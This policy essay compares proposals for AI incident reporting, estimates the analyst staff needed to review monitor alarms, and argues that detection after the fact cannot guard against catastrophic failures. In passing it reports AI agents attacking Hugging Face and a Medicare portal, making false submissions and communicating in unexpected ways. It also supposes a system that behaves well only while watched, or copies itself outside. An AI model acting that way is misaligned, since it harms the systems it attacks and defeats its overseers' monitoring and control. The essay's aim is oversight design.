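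The response to bird flu in cattle suffered because no agency had authority over the whole problem. AI incidents span even more fields, since the same agent could send a false tip to the police one day and enter a health ministry's website the next. The police and the health ministry would keep their roles under a lead agency, whose essential duties would be to receive every report, send it to the right place and make sure that someone warns the victim. Victims are easy to forget in a scheme built around developers, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves them exposed.

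The White House task force has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials. A defence department can handle secrets and act quickly, but it is less suited to dealing with complaints about chatbots, and foreign governments might hesitate to send it evidence. A regime modelled on aviation could send confidential near-miss reports to a civilian body that cannot punish anyone, such as NIST, and have another agency handle attacks.

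That agency would also need outside experts on call, as WHO has through GOARN. The skills are rare, and three visitors to OpenAI produced much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack. A university epidemiologist can join an outbreak team without learning a competitor's secrets, but many people who understand advanced models work for a rival developer. Members of an AI roster would have to settle conflicts of interest, security clearances and access to models before an incident. The roster should also include more people than one investigation needs. The pool of borrowed experts quickly ran short during COVID-19, when everyone needed help at once, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had incidents to investigate in the same few months.

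An AI incident regime could get a steady income by charging fees to the small group of wealthy AI developers, an option disease surveillance lacks because a virus has no manufacturer. New York already plans to divide the cost of its scheme among developers. With so few payers, however, each would have influence. If five companies paid equal shares, losing one would remove a fifth of the budget. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting the fees in law and adding public money from more than one government, so that the work does not depend on a single contract the way the CVE list did.

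### Three proposals and their gaps

No published proposal covers all these choices. GovAI starts from the failures of 2026 and makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reports to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace agents.
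5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours for early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons with the industry.

These recommendations would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and European law does not require an independent investigation. But none of the seven recommendations settles who would pay for the investigators or how they would handle the volume of reports. The recommendations also focus on developers, who may never learn what other people do with published weights.

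Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to write a *national security case* before releasing an AI system. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then coordinate containment, examine the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

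Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack on an electricity grid. A developer has claimed that its safeguards will stop criminals from using its model. The developer then discovers that someone has used the model to write messages that deceive grid employees, so the claim has failed. It telephones the agency six hours later, which warns the grid operator. Investigators later find the trick that defeated the safeguards, and the agency makes other developers test for it.

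This definition covers near misses without listing every possible harm. However, a company can reduce the number of incidents it has to report by making fewer or vaguer claims. Ortega recognises this and suggests that officials could review each document for essential claims. The proposal has a larger gap, since it covers only publicly released systems. OpenAI's attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, the Gemini intrusions and Anthropic's false submissions all arose in training or testing. Ortega also leaves open how developers should look for incidents, whether the rules should cover open weights and whether the agency would have enough technical skill.

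Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2024, called for compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports on matters the rules don't cover, and reports from the public. Each route can catch incidents that another misses. They also proposed common categories and an independent investigation board. This early proposal was broad, and it deliberately left the types of incident and the data to collect for later work. It describes an incident as an event that caused harm, which excludes near misses, and it does not explain how to contain an agent that is still active.

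| Proposal | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2026 | Near misses and internal tests | Funding, staffing and open weights |
| Ortega, 2025 | A report within 24 hours and power to order repairs | Incidents before public release |
| Dixon and Frase, 2024 | Reports from people outside the companies | Thresholds, deadlines and near misses |

The proposals are fairly compatible. Together, GovAI's scope, Ortega's powers and deadline, and Dixon and Frase's public reports would cover most of the incidents of 2026. All three proposals would still need enough people to read the incident reports they received.

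### How many people would it take?

Suppose a developer's agents complete five million runs a day, and its monitors raise an alarm in one run in 2,000. An analyst needs 12 minutes to check an alarm, spends six hours of each shift on checks and works 220 days a year. The first column of figures shows the staff required at this level of use, and the second shows the staff required at ten times that level.

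| | Present use | Tenfold use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a day | 5 million | 50 million |
| Alarms a day | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Hours of checking a day | 500 | 5,000 |
| Analysts on duty each day | 84 | 834 |
| Total staff | About 140 | About 1,400 |

The alarm rate is the most important assumption and the least certain. When Anthropic searched old transcripts, software flagged about 2% of them, nearly 40 times the rate assumed here. To handle ten times as much use with the same 140 people, the developer would have to cut each check to 72 seconds or make its monitors raise a tenth as many alarms per run.

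A developer could also use AI to close most alarms. If use grew tenfold and 1% of alarms were real, there would be 250 real alarms a day. An AI filter that wrongly dismissed 3% of those, about the best result in the experiments on security alerts, would miss seven or eight a day. Some would be trivial, but nobody would know which. A developer might do better to prevent alarms by giving agents fewer permissions and less internet access.

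The public agency's work grows at the same rate. If five such developers each reported every real alarm, they would send about 46,000 reports a year at present use. ASRS handled 106,087 in 2023, so a body of similar size could manage that. Tenfold use would bring about 456,000, more than four times what ASRS received. The agency would then need developers to group similar cases and inspectors to check a sample for serious cases hidden in the groups.

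### When there is no second chance

Detection and response begin after something has gone wrong. A health agency accepts that the first patients will fall ill, and a CERT usually warns other companies after one has been attacked. This is tolerable when society can recover and learn, but it does not protect against a first event that kills a large part of humanity or leaves an AI system permanently beyond human control.

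The harm from a laboratory accident depends largely on which pathogen escapes. A 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet Union killed 68 people within six weeks, but the deaths stopped because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Ortega cites an estimate that an escaped pathogen capable of causing a pandemic could kill tens of millions. Prompt notification would help in both cases, but it might come too late in the second.

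Defenders of detection and response can reply that smaller warnings will probably come first. Suppose one serious AI failure in 300 is catastrophic, a ratio taken from one of the highest estimates of near misses per harmful event in health care. If failures are independent, the chance that the first ten are all survivable is (299/300)¹⁰, or about 97%, and developers would then have ten opportunities to learn. If one failure in five is catastrophic, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

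The true ratio is unknown and could worsen suddenly when a more capable model arrives. An agent that can copy itself to outside computers may do far more damage in its first failure than earlier models did in hundreds. The assumption of independence could also fail, and the record could then look reassuring until a disaster. A system that recognised when people were watching might behave well until they could no longer stop it, and a person planning a biological attack has no reason to stage a small one first.

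Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. The near miss before the TWA crash helped only one airline's pilots. OpenAI's agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but the company did not stop them in time. So even a high chance of early warnings would not justify relying on them alone.

For dangers that allow no recovery, developers need safeguards that work before any alarm: tests before release, strong containment during those tests, and limits on what agents can reach. Near-miss reports can show where these safeguards are weak, and a serious one should stop the work until someone fixes the weakness. Publishing a powerful model's weights needs the strictest test, because the developer cannot reverse it after the first warning.
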